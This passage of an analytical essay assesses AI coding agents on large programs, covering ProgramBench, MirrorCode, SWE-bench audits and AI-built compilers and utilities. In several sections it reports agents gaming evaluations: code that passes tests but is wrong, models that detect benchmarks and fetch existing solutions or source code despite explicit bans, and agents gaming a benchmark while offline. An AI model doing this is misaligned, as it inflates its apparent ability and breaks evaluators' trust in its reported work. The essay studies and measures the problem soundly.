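In practice, the number of tasks solved at least once and the number solved every time are closer together than independent tries would produce, because some tasks are easy enough to solve every time and others are too hard to solve at all. Senior SWE-Bench allows a similar comparison between three models instead of three tries. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced tasteful solutions to 33 of 95 tasks. At least one of them solved 55 tasks (58%), and all three solved 13 (14%). If their successes were independent, those numbers would be about 69 and 4. Repeated tries by one model would probably overlap even more.

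The same runs can score high or low depending on the measure. Suppose an AI solves a task in four of five runs. Any three of the five runs include at least one success, so the estimated pass@3 is 100%. But only four of the ten possible groups of three are all successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 40%.

pass@*k* is useful when something can pick out the successful try, as a proof checker can for a proof. A customer who receives three large programs and cannot tell which one is right gains little from a high pass@3. pass^*k* is closer to what Marcus meant by "reliably".

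### Code that satisfies the grader

Coding agents sometimes write code that passes tests but is wrong, partly because of how people train and use them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If tests set the score, wrong code that passes scores as well as correct code. A similar problem arises when an agent keeps revising a program until the tests pass, or when a developer generates 50 versions and keeps one that passes. The more versions they try, the more chances there are for a wrong one to pass.

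A faulty fix can pass the tests without any intention to cheat. Wu and colleagues describe older repair programs that had no language model and searched through possible edits. Some of these programs' fixes passed the tests but damaged the software being repaired. In experiments on the PHP interpreter, the edited interpreter was part of the system that checked its own test results.

A study that Wu and colleagues review measured the effect in language models on 449 tasks. An AI wrote both the fixes and a set of tests, and hidden tests then checked the fixes that had passed the AI-written tests. The models could also use the AI-written tests to revise their fixes.

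| Model | Passed the AI-written tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of fixes that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. Across the two models, the number of fixes that passed the visible tests rose by 44, but the number that passed those tests and failed the other set rose by 27. About three fifths of the apparent improvement was therefore false.

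Better AI-written tests would reduce the problem, but good tests are hard to write. The SWEPatchTest benchmark checks whether AI-written tests can separate right fixes from wrong ones in large pools. The best setup's tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks. They also accepted every right fix in the pool and rejected every wrong one in only 9.2% of tasks. This standard is strict, since each task has more than 130 fixes on average. The benchmark also relied on the original benchmarks' imperfect tests to determine which fixes were right.

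Newer models sometimes look for the answer instead of working it out. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of identifying its task as part of a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Ehrenberg, these signs tended to appear alongside searches for existing solutions. In the benchmark's first results, under 1% of trials had shown signs of reward hacking, meaning that the AI got its score in a way the graders didn't intend. After testing Fable 5, Snorkel AI restricted internet access and left out 12 of the 100 tasks because at least one agent had successfully cheated on each.

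A copied solution may be good code, so this kind of cheating mainly exaggerates what the AI can do by itself. Agents have also copied solutions when asked to rebuild whole programs.

### From small changes to 10,000 lines

The changes in these benchmarks are small. Vals AI lists 455 of the 500 Verified tasks as less than an hour's work, and the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study looked at changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

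The audits still allow a rough estimate of bug density. If 15–20% of passing AI fixes contain a mistake, and AI fixes are about as long as human ones, there are 9 to 12 wrong fixes per thousand changed lines. This is within McConnell's 2004 range for typical delivered software, and a 10,000-line program with the same density would have around 100 bugs.

That figure may not hold for a current AI. The fixes came from agents from 2025 or earlier, and people tend to file issues about code that is already difficult. An agent that writes a whole program can also go back and correct its earlier mistakes, which it can't do in a benchmark of single fixes.

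The audits also can't show whether people would have done better. *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* both use the developers' fix as the standard of correctness, so that fix can hardly ever count as wrong. METR had maintainers judge human and AI fixes side by side, but the human fixes had already been reviewed and revised.

An AI that often gets 17-line fixes wrong is unlikely to write 10,000 lines without a bug, but one that gets nearly all of them right may still fail at the larger job. In a SWE-bench task, the developers have already decided how the parts of the program fit together, and regression tests built up over years can catch much of what a new change breaks. For a new program, the AI has to design the structure itself and, unless someone else supplies tests, write those too.

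## Experiments in which AI rebuilds whole programs

ProgramBench and MirrorCode, two benchmarks from 2026, give an AI a working program without its source code and require it to write a new one that behaves the same way. The original program is the specification, so anyone can check the correct output by running it. Many of the originals have more than 10,000 lines, which makes these experiments a closer test of Marcus's claim than benchmarks of single fixes.

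### How ProgramBench works

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks, in each of which an AI rebuilds an open-source program. Most of the originals are written in Rust, Go, C or C++, and they range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The AI receives the compiled program, its user documentation, and any files it could not reasonably make, such as images. It can run the program as often as it likes, but it cannot read the program's machine code or use the internet. It chooses the programming language and structure of the new version.

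Hidden tests then check what the new program prints, the files it creates, and its exit code, which reports success or failure. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these tests. Unlike the AI being tested, this agent could read the original source code, and it kept adding tests to run lines of code that earlier tests had missed. It also reused suitable tests written by the program's developers.

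Some tests were too weak at first, for example because they checked only that the program finished without an error. An automatic filter flagged such tests for rewriting, which cut the share of tests that a deliberately useless program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues deleted the tests that the useless program still passed, along with any that the original program failed or passed only some of the time.

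| | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in the original | 8,635 | 212 | 2,701,283 |
| Code files in the original | 50 | 1 | 5,342 |
| People who contributed to it | 22 | 1 | 422 |
| Hidden tests | 770 | 224 | 14,645 |

An agent may take up to 1,000 steps and six hours per program. The main score is the share of programs fully resolved, meaning that the new version passes every hidden test and the agent did not cheat. A looser score counts programs whose new version passes at least 95% of the tests.

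### From no programs to about a fifth

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues gave nine models one attempt at each of the 200 programs, and no model fully resolved any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 95% on slightly fewer. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach 95% on any program.

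The first success came within a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two settings, once in C and once in Python. The program, cmatrix, plays an animation in the terminal. It is one of the easiest in the set, according to John Yang's interview in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). The researchers kept only tests that the original program passes every time, so any part of the animation that varies at random probably went unchecked.

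By autumn 2026, websites that collect benchmark results listed much higher scores. The highest scores were about 19% of programs fully resolved and about 70% passing at least 95% of their tests. These figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence of rapid progress than of any one model's exact score.

Scores recorded for Claude Fable 5 in June may largely reflect the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards refused some requests and passed others to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

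The software around the model also affects the score. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured the average share of tests passed per program. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 71.5% in a system that stopped between rounds of work to assess its progress, list possible next steps and choose the most useful one. A simpler controller with the same workers and limit of 1,200 model calls averaged 63.7%, so the more careful planning accounted for over half of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.8, the new system added less than two points to the 65.5% that the model averaged in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

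Averages like these don't show how many programs were finished. An average of 71.5% could come from programs that all work moderately well, or from a mix in which most are perfect and the rest hardly run.

### The last five percent

If a single system achieved both top autumn scores, it fully resolved 38 programs and came close on another 102. A system can come close on a program with 770 tests while failing up to 38 of them.

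Those last failures are hard to remove. If tests failed independently, a program with a 99% chance of passing each one would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of passing all 770. But real failures come in groups, because one mistake in how a program formats numbers might fail thirty tests at once. Perfect scores are therefore more common than this calculation suggests, and an agent can fix many failures by correcting one mistake.

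For the same reason, the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of the program works. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can mean a solution is fundamentally flawed. A compression tool, for instance, could pass 95% of its tests and still corrupt every file above a certain size.

The fully resolved score is more relevant to "bug-free" software. But by the rule of three, even passing all 770 tests doesn't rule out a failure every few hundred uses.

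Agents in these experiments have an unusually good test oracle, since they can run the original program on any input and compare the results. A bug survives because the agent never tries an input that exposes it, or because the agent notices the difference but fails to correct it. Yang describes the benchmark as a test of curiosity, because a good programmer who hasn't explored the original enough will still fail.

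An experiment in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. A lead agent handed out work to helpers, and the researchers varied the stage at which it did so. Helpers were most valuable when they explored the original program before anyone wrote code. Teams that used helpers only for this planning stage scored as well as teams that used them throughout, at half the cost. Using more than four helpers to check the finished code made little difference, because the extra helpers discovered little new about the program.

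The teams beat agents working alone, but they cost three to seven times as much, and the gains were largest on the easy programs. Samway and colleagues found a cheaper mix in which a strong lead model wrote the code and weaker models explored. When the weaker models wrote code instead, the team did worse than the strong model alone.

Agents also stop too early. In the May experiment, they submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, well before they ran out of steps or time. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and typically wrote nearly all of its code in one go. In 39.5% of its runs, it never modified a file after creating it, so it cannot have corrected much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and revised its files often, yet it reached 95% on fewer programs than Claude Opus 4.7, whose median was 157.

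### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode has fewer programs and much larger budgets. METR funded it and developed it with Epoch AI. Preliminary results came out in April (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026), and the full benchmark followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

MirrorCode has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. As in ProgramBench, the AI can run the original program and read its documentation but cannot see its source code or use the internet. Because the AI cannot download other people's libraries, MirrorCode comes close to meeting Marcus's condition that gluing existing code together doesn't count.

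The biggest difference is that the AI can see some of the tests and score its code against them any number of times while it works. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests, because an agent that saw them all could store the right answer to each one. The tests come from the original program's own test suites, real-world data and language models. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must reproduce every output exactly, including error messages. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

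The benchmark also makes cheating difficult. It scores the code in a separate environment where the original program is absent, so a new version that secretly calls the original will fail. When agents were told to try to cheat, none succeeded against the current version.

For the leaderboard, models must write each of the 15 medium and large programs in two languages, generally the popular Go and the much less common Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The score is the average success rate over all attempts, so a task solved in only one of three attempts earns a third of the credit.

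At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

These scores came from the benchmark's paper, which used all 25 programs, more languages for the small and medium ones, and a budget of 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs, so its set of tasks is harder and its scores are not comparable with the June figures.

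Failed attempts on MirrorCode usually passed at least 90% of the tests. ProgramBench results followed the same pattern by autumn. Many programs were nearly right, but far fewer were completely right.

### The gotree case

In the best-known MirrorCode result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program for evolutionary trees. Gotree has about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, and the rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

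Epoch AI describes the gotree task as solved, but reports in a note on the same page that the best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed a test of an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes the dates attached to a tree. Gotree is therefore unsolved by the benchmark's own threshold of 100%.

A biologist who never uses that command would not notice the bug. This version of gotree is not literally bug-free, but it might be excellent when judged by its fitness for use, and one known bug in a program of this size would be far below the usual density for human code.

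The program could also have other bugs that the tests missed. Even if all 2,001 tests had been random samples of real use, with one failure the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 420 uses. The agent also presumably saw most of the tests while it worked. If gotree had the average share of hidden tests, only about 680 of the 2,001 were independent checks on the finished work.

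The case is still strong evidence of how much AI can do. A 16,000-line program with 40 commands requires a coherent design, and a poorly designed one would probably fail far more than one test.

### The same model, two very different scores

In May, Claude Opus 4.7 fully resolved none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. In June, it solved more than half of the tasks in MirrorCode. Both benchmarks require a perfect score on their tests, so the difference in results must come from other differences between the experiments.

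One obvious difference is the amount of work the agents did. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, about one sixty-sixth of the cost of rebuilding gotree. Higher limits alone would not have changed this, because agents on ProgramBench rarely reached the limits they had. An agent on MirrorCode can see from the visible tests that it isn't finished, but an agent on ProgramBench that believes it has finished has to look for evidence that it hasn't.

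MirrorCode's visible tests also show an agent what kinds of input the hidden tests are likely to contain, so it can concentrate on the parts of the program that matter for grading. In ProgramBench, the agent has to guess which parts matter from the documentation and from running the program.

The choice of programs probably matters too. MirrorCode tried to exclude programs that would be unfair to rebuild from the outside, and its 25 programs include several small ones that models reliably solve. ProgramBench has eight times as many programs, but they were collected automatically, with much less human attention to each.

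These differences make it hard to say which benchmark is closer to ordinary programming. A professional developer usually has some tests and can spend days on a program, as in MirrorCode. But a customer who orders a new program rarely supplies hundreds of worked examples, so ProgramBench is more realistic in that respect.

### Above and below 10,000 lines

Results on MirrorCode depend strongly on program size. All the models tested in June reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, which generates identifiers, but none solved a large one. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, but it presumably failed, since no model had solved a large program by then.

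Gotree, at 16,000 lines, is close to the largest program that models could rebuild in the first half of 2026. One of MirrorCode's developers wrote in an online discussion that Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild nearly every program up to that size. Its attempts to rebuild the 61,000-line Pkl had failed with a budget of 1 billion tokens, or about $550, but the developer thought a larger budget might be enough.

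A program's line count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to rebuild. Yang and colleagues found that different models tended to struggle with the same programs. Small command-line tools were easier for all of them, but none could rebuild FFmpeg, PHP or the typesetting program Typst. FFmpeg is long, but it is also hard because it handles a huge number of audio and video formats, and an agent has to discover how the original treats each one.

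Half of the programs in ProgramBench have fewer than 8,635 lines, so a system could fully resolve 19% of the set, or 38 programs, without rebuilding any of more than 10,000 lines. The 70% figure is more informative because it represents 140 programs. At most 100 of them can come from the shorter half, so at least 40 must have 8,635 lines or more. If the figure is right, by autumn AI was producing nearly correct versions of dozens of programs around or above Marcus's 10,000 lines.

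However, the AI's programs are usually much shorter than the originals. Among attempts in the May experiment that passed at least 75% of the tests, the AI's version had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original. Only 15% of these attempts produced more code than the original. The AI's version of a 10,000-line program might thus contain 4,000 lines, which would not meet Marcus's requirement if a judge counted the AI's lines.

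A shorter program may be just as good, because some of the originals probably contain old code that does nothing useful. But it may also be shorter because the AI left out code for rare cases. The median attempt in this group may have failed up to a quarter of its tests, so missing features probably explain at least part of the difference in length.

### Remembering and looking up the code

The originals are open-source programs, so models were probably trained on their source code. A model that has memorized gotree can copy its design, or even long passages of its code, and the benchmark would then overstate how well the model could write something new.

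Epoch AI tested the models for signs that they had memorized each program. Models rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed on others for which it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

Yang and colleagues also required the AI to use a different programming language from the original, which makes word-for-word copying useless. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the others hardly changed. If most of the performance had come from copying remembered code, every model's score should have fallen.

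Neither check rules out subtler kinds of memory. A model that can't reproduce a program's code may still have learned from manuals and forum posts what the program prints when a user makes a common mistake. This would help it rebuild the program in any language, but such information would help much less with a program that a company has just invented.

Looking up the source code is a more direct shortcut. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with internet access and explicitly banned cheating, they flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Between 79% and 95% of the flagged attempts involved finding the original source code. GPT-5 mini cheated on only 1% of programs.

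It wasn't always clear what counted as cheating. Nine language models judged each attempt by majority vote, and the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs for the three models that cheated most. In one case, five judges applied the ban to the website SourceForge, while four applied it only to GitHub.

The benchmark blocks all internet access because nobody had a reliable way to let an agent read language documentation or related code without also letting it copy the answer. Some critics objected, since human programmers use the internet all the time, and Yang agrees that reading such material would be useful to an agent.

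Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores dropped sharply with internet access restricted and the project's later history hidden.

Blocking the internet doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. Snorkel AI (2026) mentions that the ProgramBench team later wrote about agents gaming the benchmark while offline. A high score is therefore more convincing if someone has also read through the agents' attempts.

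### Tests that may be impossible to pass

Soon after ProgramBench appeared, a critic argued online that the benchmark was impossible. The critic began with an extreme case in which a program behaves normally except when a user types a secret phrase, and a hidden test uses that phrase. Even a skilled agent would have no reason to try that phrase, so it would fail the test for a reason unrelated to programming.

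The critic thought that the real benchmark has a milder version of this problem, because the agent that writes the tests can read source code that the agent taking them cannot. For example, the critic reported that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for DNA and protein sequences, use two subcommands that do not appear in the documentation supplied to the AI.

Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 programs for this problem and found no tests that used options or subcommands missing from the program's documentation. They also found only five programs whose output could plausibly depend on details such as how a computer rounds numbers, and no tests that relied on such details. The two accounts seem to conflict over seqtk, unless the program's built-in help lists the subcommands and the written documentation does not.

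Later results have partly answered the criticism that the benchmark is impossible, since AI has fully resolved 38 of its 200 programs. Yang remarks that people had called SWE-bench impossible too. But these successes don't show that the other 162 programs have fair tests. A single unfair test is enough to prevent a program from ever being fully resolved. If a third of the programs had such a test, no system could score above 67%.

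The 95% score is much less sensitive to this problem, since a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still reach it. But a program with real bugs can reach it too. The gap between 19% and 70% therefore probably includes both programs with real mistakes and programs with tests that no outsider could be expected to pass. Someone would have to read the failed tests to count each kind.

Another reader complained that 79 of one program's tests, about a tenth of the total, were ignored because the original program failed them. Ignoring those tests was right, and they cannot have lowered any score. But they suggest that the agent that wrote the tests made a fair number of mistakes.

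A human baseline would help settle the matter, but it would be expensive because a single program might take a person weeks or months. A programmer who tried some of the MirrorCode tasks by hand doubted that they had ever reached a perfect score, even after using random inputs to look for unusual cases. They pointed out that most programs have bugs, which an exact copy has to reproduce.

In these experiments, the original program is the specification, so its behavior is correct by definition and any departure from it counts as a bug. If the original contained the `write_row` function, a new version that put quotation marks around `Lovelace, Ada` would fail the test, although most users would prefer it.

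### What the tests leave out

Some programs' grades may be too high, because even hundreds of tests cover only part of what a program does. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, Cheng (2026) doubts the quality of AI-written tests but accepts that a small research team could hardly have written so many by hand.

Yang and colleagues compared their AI-written tests with those of the programs' own developers. In a sample of 100 programs, the AI-written tests ran an average of 79.7% of the code, against 56.8% for the developers' tests. This comparison favors the AI a little, because most of these projects have no dedicated tests of the whole program. For 12 programs that do, the AI-written tests ran an average of 62.2% of the code, against 66.1% for the developers' tests.

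Test coverage is far below average for some programs. The tests for FFmpeg reach only 47% of its code, and those for Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, reach 13%. An AI could leave out most of Doxygen's features and still get a perfect score. Running a line of code once also doesn't test it on every kind of input, as `write_row` showed.

Speed and memory use don't count, so a new version could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Users of a compression tool or a database would regard that as a serious defect, and a specification for such software would normally rule it out.

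A fully resolved program may therefore still have many bugs, while an unresolved one has at least one if the tests are fair. An online commenter suggested a stricter procedure in which a second AI reads both programs and searches for an input that makes them behave differently. The first AI would then fix the problem, and they would repeat this until the second AI found no more differences. This form of differential testing would target the bugs that a fixed set of tests misses, but its results would depend on how good the second AI was at finding differences.

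### A working program to copy

Cheng also objects that real projects don't start with a finished program that does everything the customer wants. Outside reverse engineering, Cheng has not seen a development task that resembles ProgramBench.

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a particular option. In both cases, the developer has to decide what to ask, and a forgotten question can lead to a bug. But a product manager can't answer thousands of questions an hour, may contradict an earlier answer, and often hasn't thought about the unusual cases.

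An agent rebuilding a program can use the original to resolve every ambiguity in the specification and to get the expected output for any test it can think of. This removes two of the biggest obstacles to writing correct software. Hamidi and colleagues found that models trigger many bugs without detecting them because they get the expected output wrong. An agent with the original program can avoid that mistake.

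In another way, rebuilding is harder than ordinary work, because the AI has to match the original program's behavior exactly. An agent that designs a new program can choose simpler behavior, and a customer would rarely care whether its error messages matched an older program's wording. Even so, having the original to check against probably makes the task easier overall. An AI that makes mistakes when it can check every answer is likely to make more when it can check only a few. Marcus's claim is about the second situation, in which the AI has a specification in ordinary language or a user who can't read code.

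### Starting from a description

Other benchmarks begin with a written description, but several also supply much of the design. For Commit0, researchers removed the working code from 54 Python libraries but left the names of the functions and classes. The AI has to write the missing code, and it can see the tests. Samway and colleagues describe a subset of 16 of these libraries as nearly saturated, probably because models saw the original code in training.

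DevBench supplies a product requirements document and design diagrams. NL2Repo-Bench describes the expected structure in ordinary language and leaves the AI to create the folders and files. Yang and colleagues argue that all these benchmarks still prescribe too much, since the AI doesn't have to decide how to divide the program into parts. In the team experiment, extra agents helped most with exploring and planning on ProgramBench, but they helped most with writing the code on Commit0, because much of the plan is already given there.

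Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, comes closer to a real customer's request. The AI has to build a whole application from a description in ordinary language. The descriptions are based on popular consumer applications, startup ideas and case studies from consulting companies. The applications include a social media site called Zeeter, a daily habit tracker and a portal for managing classrooms.

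Vals AI made the descriptions longer than the short prompts people often type into AI coding tools, but much shorter than a full requirements document. It wanted independent developers to each be able to build an application from the description and pass all the tests. This standard is sensible, but it limits what the tests can check. If the description leaves out what happens when two people edit the same entry at once, a fair test can't require a particular result, even though the application's users will eventually encounter the situation. In a rebuilding benchmark, the original program's behavior determines the correct result in such cases, which is a good reason to use such a benchmark despite Cheng's objection.

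### Code that has to change later

Programs in use keep changing, but neither ProgramBench nor MirrorCode tests whether the AI can extend what it has built. The code itself gives some indication of how well the AI could extend it.

Among the more successful attempts in the May experiment, the AI's programs had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals. They had 10% to 29% as many functions, depending on the model, and the functions were longer. One model's functions averaged 42 lines, compared with 26 in the originals. A program that keeps most of its code in one file can work well when delivered, but it tends to be harder to change safely because a programmer has to understand more of it at once.

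Yang would not be satisfied with a model that scored 80% on ProgramBench by writing everything in Python in single files. He suggests comparing solutions by how easily the next developer could extend them. An experiment to test this would give the AI one program and a long series of requests, and rerun all earlier tests after each change. Bugs could accumulate across changes, as they do in real software.

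## Case reports of large programs written by AI agents

Outside benchmarks, AI agents have written programs of 100,000 lines or more. Some of the developers who ran the agents have published the code, so other people can look for bugs that the original tests missed.

### Claude's C compiler

In early 2026, a team of 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in about 100,000 lines of Rust code. A compiler translates the code that people write into machine instructions, and a faulty one can silently add bugs to the programs it compiles. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000.

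Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that was compatible with GCC, a widely used free C compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. The compiler could use no outside code except Rust's standard library, and the agents had no internet access. Carlini specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents.

Most agents chose their own tasks, usually the next obvious problem. A script restarted each agent whenever it finished a task. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement` in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. A few agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

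Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Carlini found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests after watching what the agents got wrong. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents, because compiling it is one giant task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files compiled by the new compiler, and an agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug.

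The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It could also build the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

Carlini also lists the compiler's faults. It could not build some programs. Its assembler and linker, which carry out the last steps of making a runnable file, were buggy. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC to compile that part.

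Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change but still could not get several faults fixed. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

### What outsiders found

A compiler written by AI agents can build Linux, but when outsiders tested it on randomly generated C programs, it miscompiled 14 of 101 from a generator called Csmith and 5 of 101 from another called YARPGen. A miscompiled program runs, but it does something the C standard doesn't allow.

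Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group wrote both generators, then looked for the causes. Whenever a YARPGen program exposed a miscompilation, Regehr shrank the program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the compiler and add a test for the bug. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more miscompilations. A run of about 200,000 Csmith programs also found none, even though Regehr hadn't used Csmith to find any of the 11 bugs.

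A handful of bugs had therefore caused nearly all of these failures, much as a few bugs did in Adams's IBM data. By the rule of three, the repaired compiler miscompiles fewer than about one in 67,000 programs from each generator, down from one in seven for Csmith. But both generators use only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that there are more bugs outside that subset.

Judging by the descriptions of the fixes, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of whole numbers. For example, one optimization relied on every unsigned 32-bit number fitting into a signed one, whose largest value is only half as big. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of a programmer who hasn't read the C standard closely, and doesn't think the group ever found one like them in GCC.

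Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found the code surprisingly well organized, but the compiler accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject. For example, it allows arithmetic on a whole data record as if it were a number. Language models learn mostly from code that compiles, which contains no errors of this kind. Compiling Linux or Doom wouldn't reveal the problem, because their code is valid. The compiler also contains code for a common optimization that it never performs.

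Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, argues in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several of that compiler's design choices look aimed at passing tests, and that it will not generalize well beyond its test suite. Regehr found that 11 repairs were enough for it to handle 400,000 unfamiliar programs, which would be unlikely if the whole design had been fitted to its tests. Lattner's criticism does apply well to invalid programs, which the tests seem to have neglected.

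They also differ on how much of the compiler is original. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, into Rust. Shape of Code searched for some of the code's comments elsewhere and found no matches, but a translation could easily have new comments. Either way, the model's training data certainly included many compilers.

Agents have since written another C compiler in Rust, called jcc. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports that this took about 123 hours, and that jcc passed all 220 tests in one public suite and 32 of 36 in another. The researchers also ran the same 100 Csmith programs at three stages of the work. Even if jcc compiled all 100 correctly, its miscompilation rate could still be 3%, so a longer search like Regehr's could find many bugs. At one point an agent accidentally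 saved 74,107 lines of compiler output into the project, which would have made the program look far longer than it was.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, announced that its agents had written more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Cursor published the code, and developers who downloaded it soon complained that it would not compile. After Cursor fixed it, other people could build the browser and display real web pages, though with visible mistakes.

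Readers of the code also noticed that the browser relied on existing libraries for some central jobs, such as parsing HTML, the language of web pages, although Cursor had presented it as built from scratch. Marcus excluded programs that glue libraries together, so a judge would have to decide how much of the million lines did more than connect libraries.

The browser is ten times as long as the C compiler, but the evidence that it works is much weaker. Carlini gave test scores and a list of large programs the compiler built. Cursor mainly offered a line count and pictures of web pages, and a page can look roughly right while much of the browser is wrong.

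### Three utilities rebuilt from their manuals

The cases closest to Marcus's claim are smaller programs. Three of the ten Linux utilities in Shafique's fuzzing study have more than 10,000 lines: `dash`, which runs typed commands; `less`, which displays long files a screen at a time; and `make`, which works out the steps for building other software. Agents led by Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them in C from the published manuals.

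The agents could not read or run the original programs. They wrote tests from the manuals and added any public tests the originals had. When the manual and the tests did not answer a question, a person could run the original and tell the agents what it did. Fresh agents then audited the code for missing features and security flaws, and sent it back for repair until they found nothing serious or reached a limit of 20 security audits.

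| Program | Lines, AI version | Lines, human version | Distinct fuzzing failures, AI version | Distinct fuzzing failures, human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dash` | 12,662 | 10,416 | 0 | 2 |
| `less` | 19,582 | 17,517 | 0 | 3 |
| `make` | 14,378 | 15,158 | 0 | 1 |

Across all ten utilities, fuzzing found 5 distinct failures in the AI versions and 19 in the human ones. Three of the five came from existing libraries that the AI versions used.

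These results are impressive for programs of this size, but fuzzing counted only crashes and hangs, and the developers had already found serious faults of other kinds. In the new version of `less`, eleven command-line options had no effect. This went undetected through four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

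The new `make` passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 audits, but it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel, PostgreSQL and the video converter FFmpeg. Adding the missing features and finishing the incomplete ones took about another week.

The new programs avoided some crashes by supporting less than the originals do. The human-written `dash` crashes on an unusual combination of two features, which the AI version rejects as a syntax error. The AI version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program and one of the smaller utilities, avoids a crash involving international characters because it never turns on support for them, so it silently discards any that a user types. Other differences were improvements. The original `make` can crash when a definition refers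 to itself indirectly, while the AI version limits how deep such references can go and reports an error.

An audit could also introduce a bug. An agent changed `grep`, which searches text, to reject a negative limit on the number of results because of a mistaken audit finding. The manual says that a negative number means no limit, and the change was reversed in the next audit.

### Porting half a million lines

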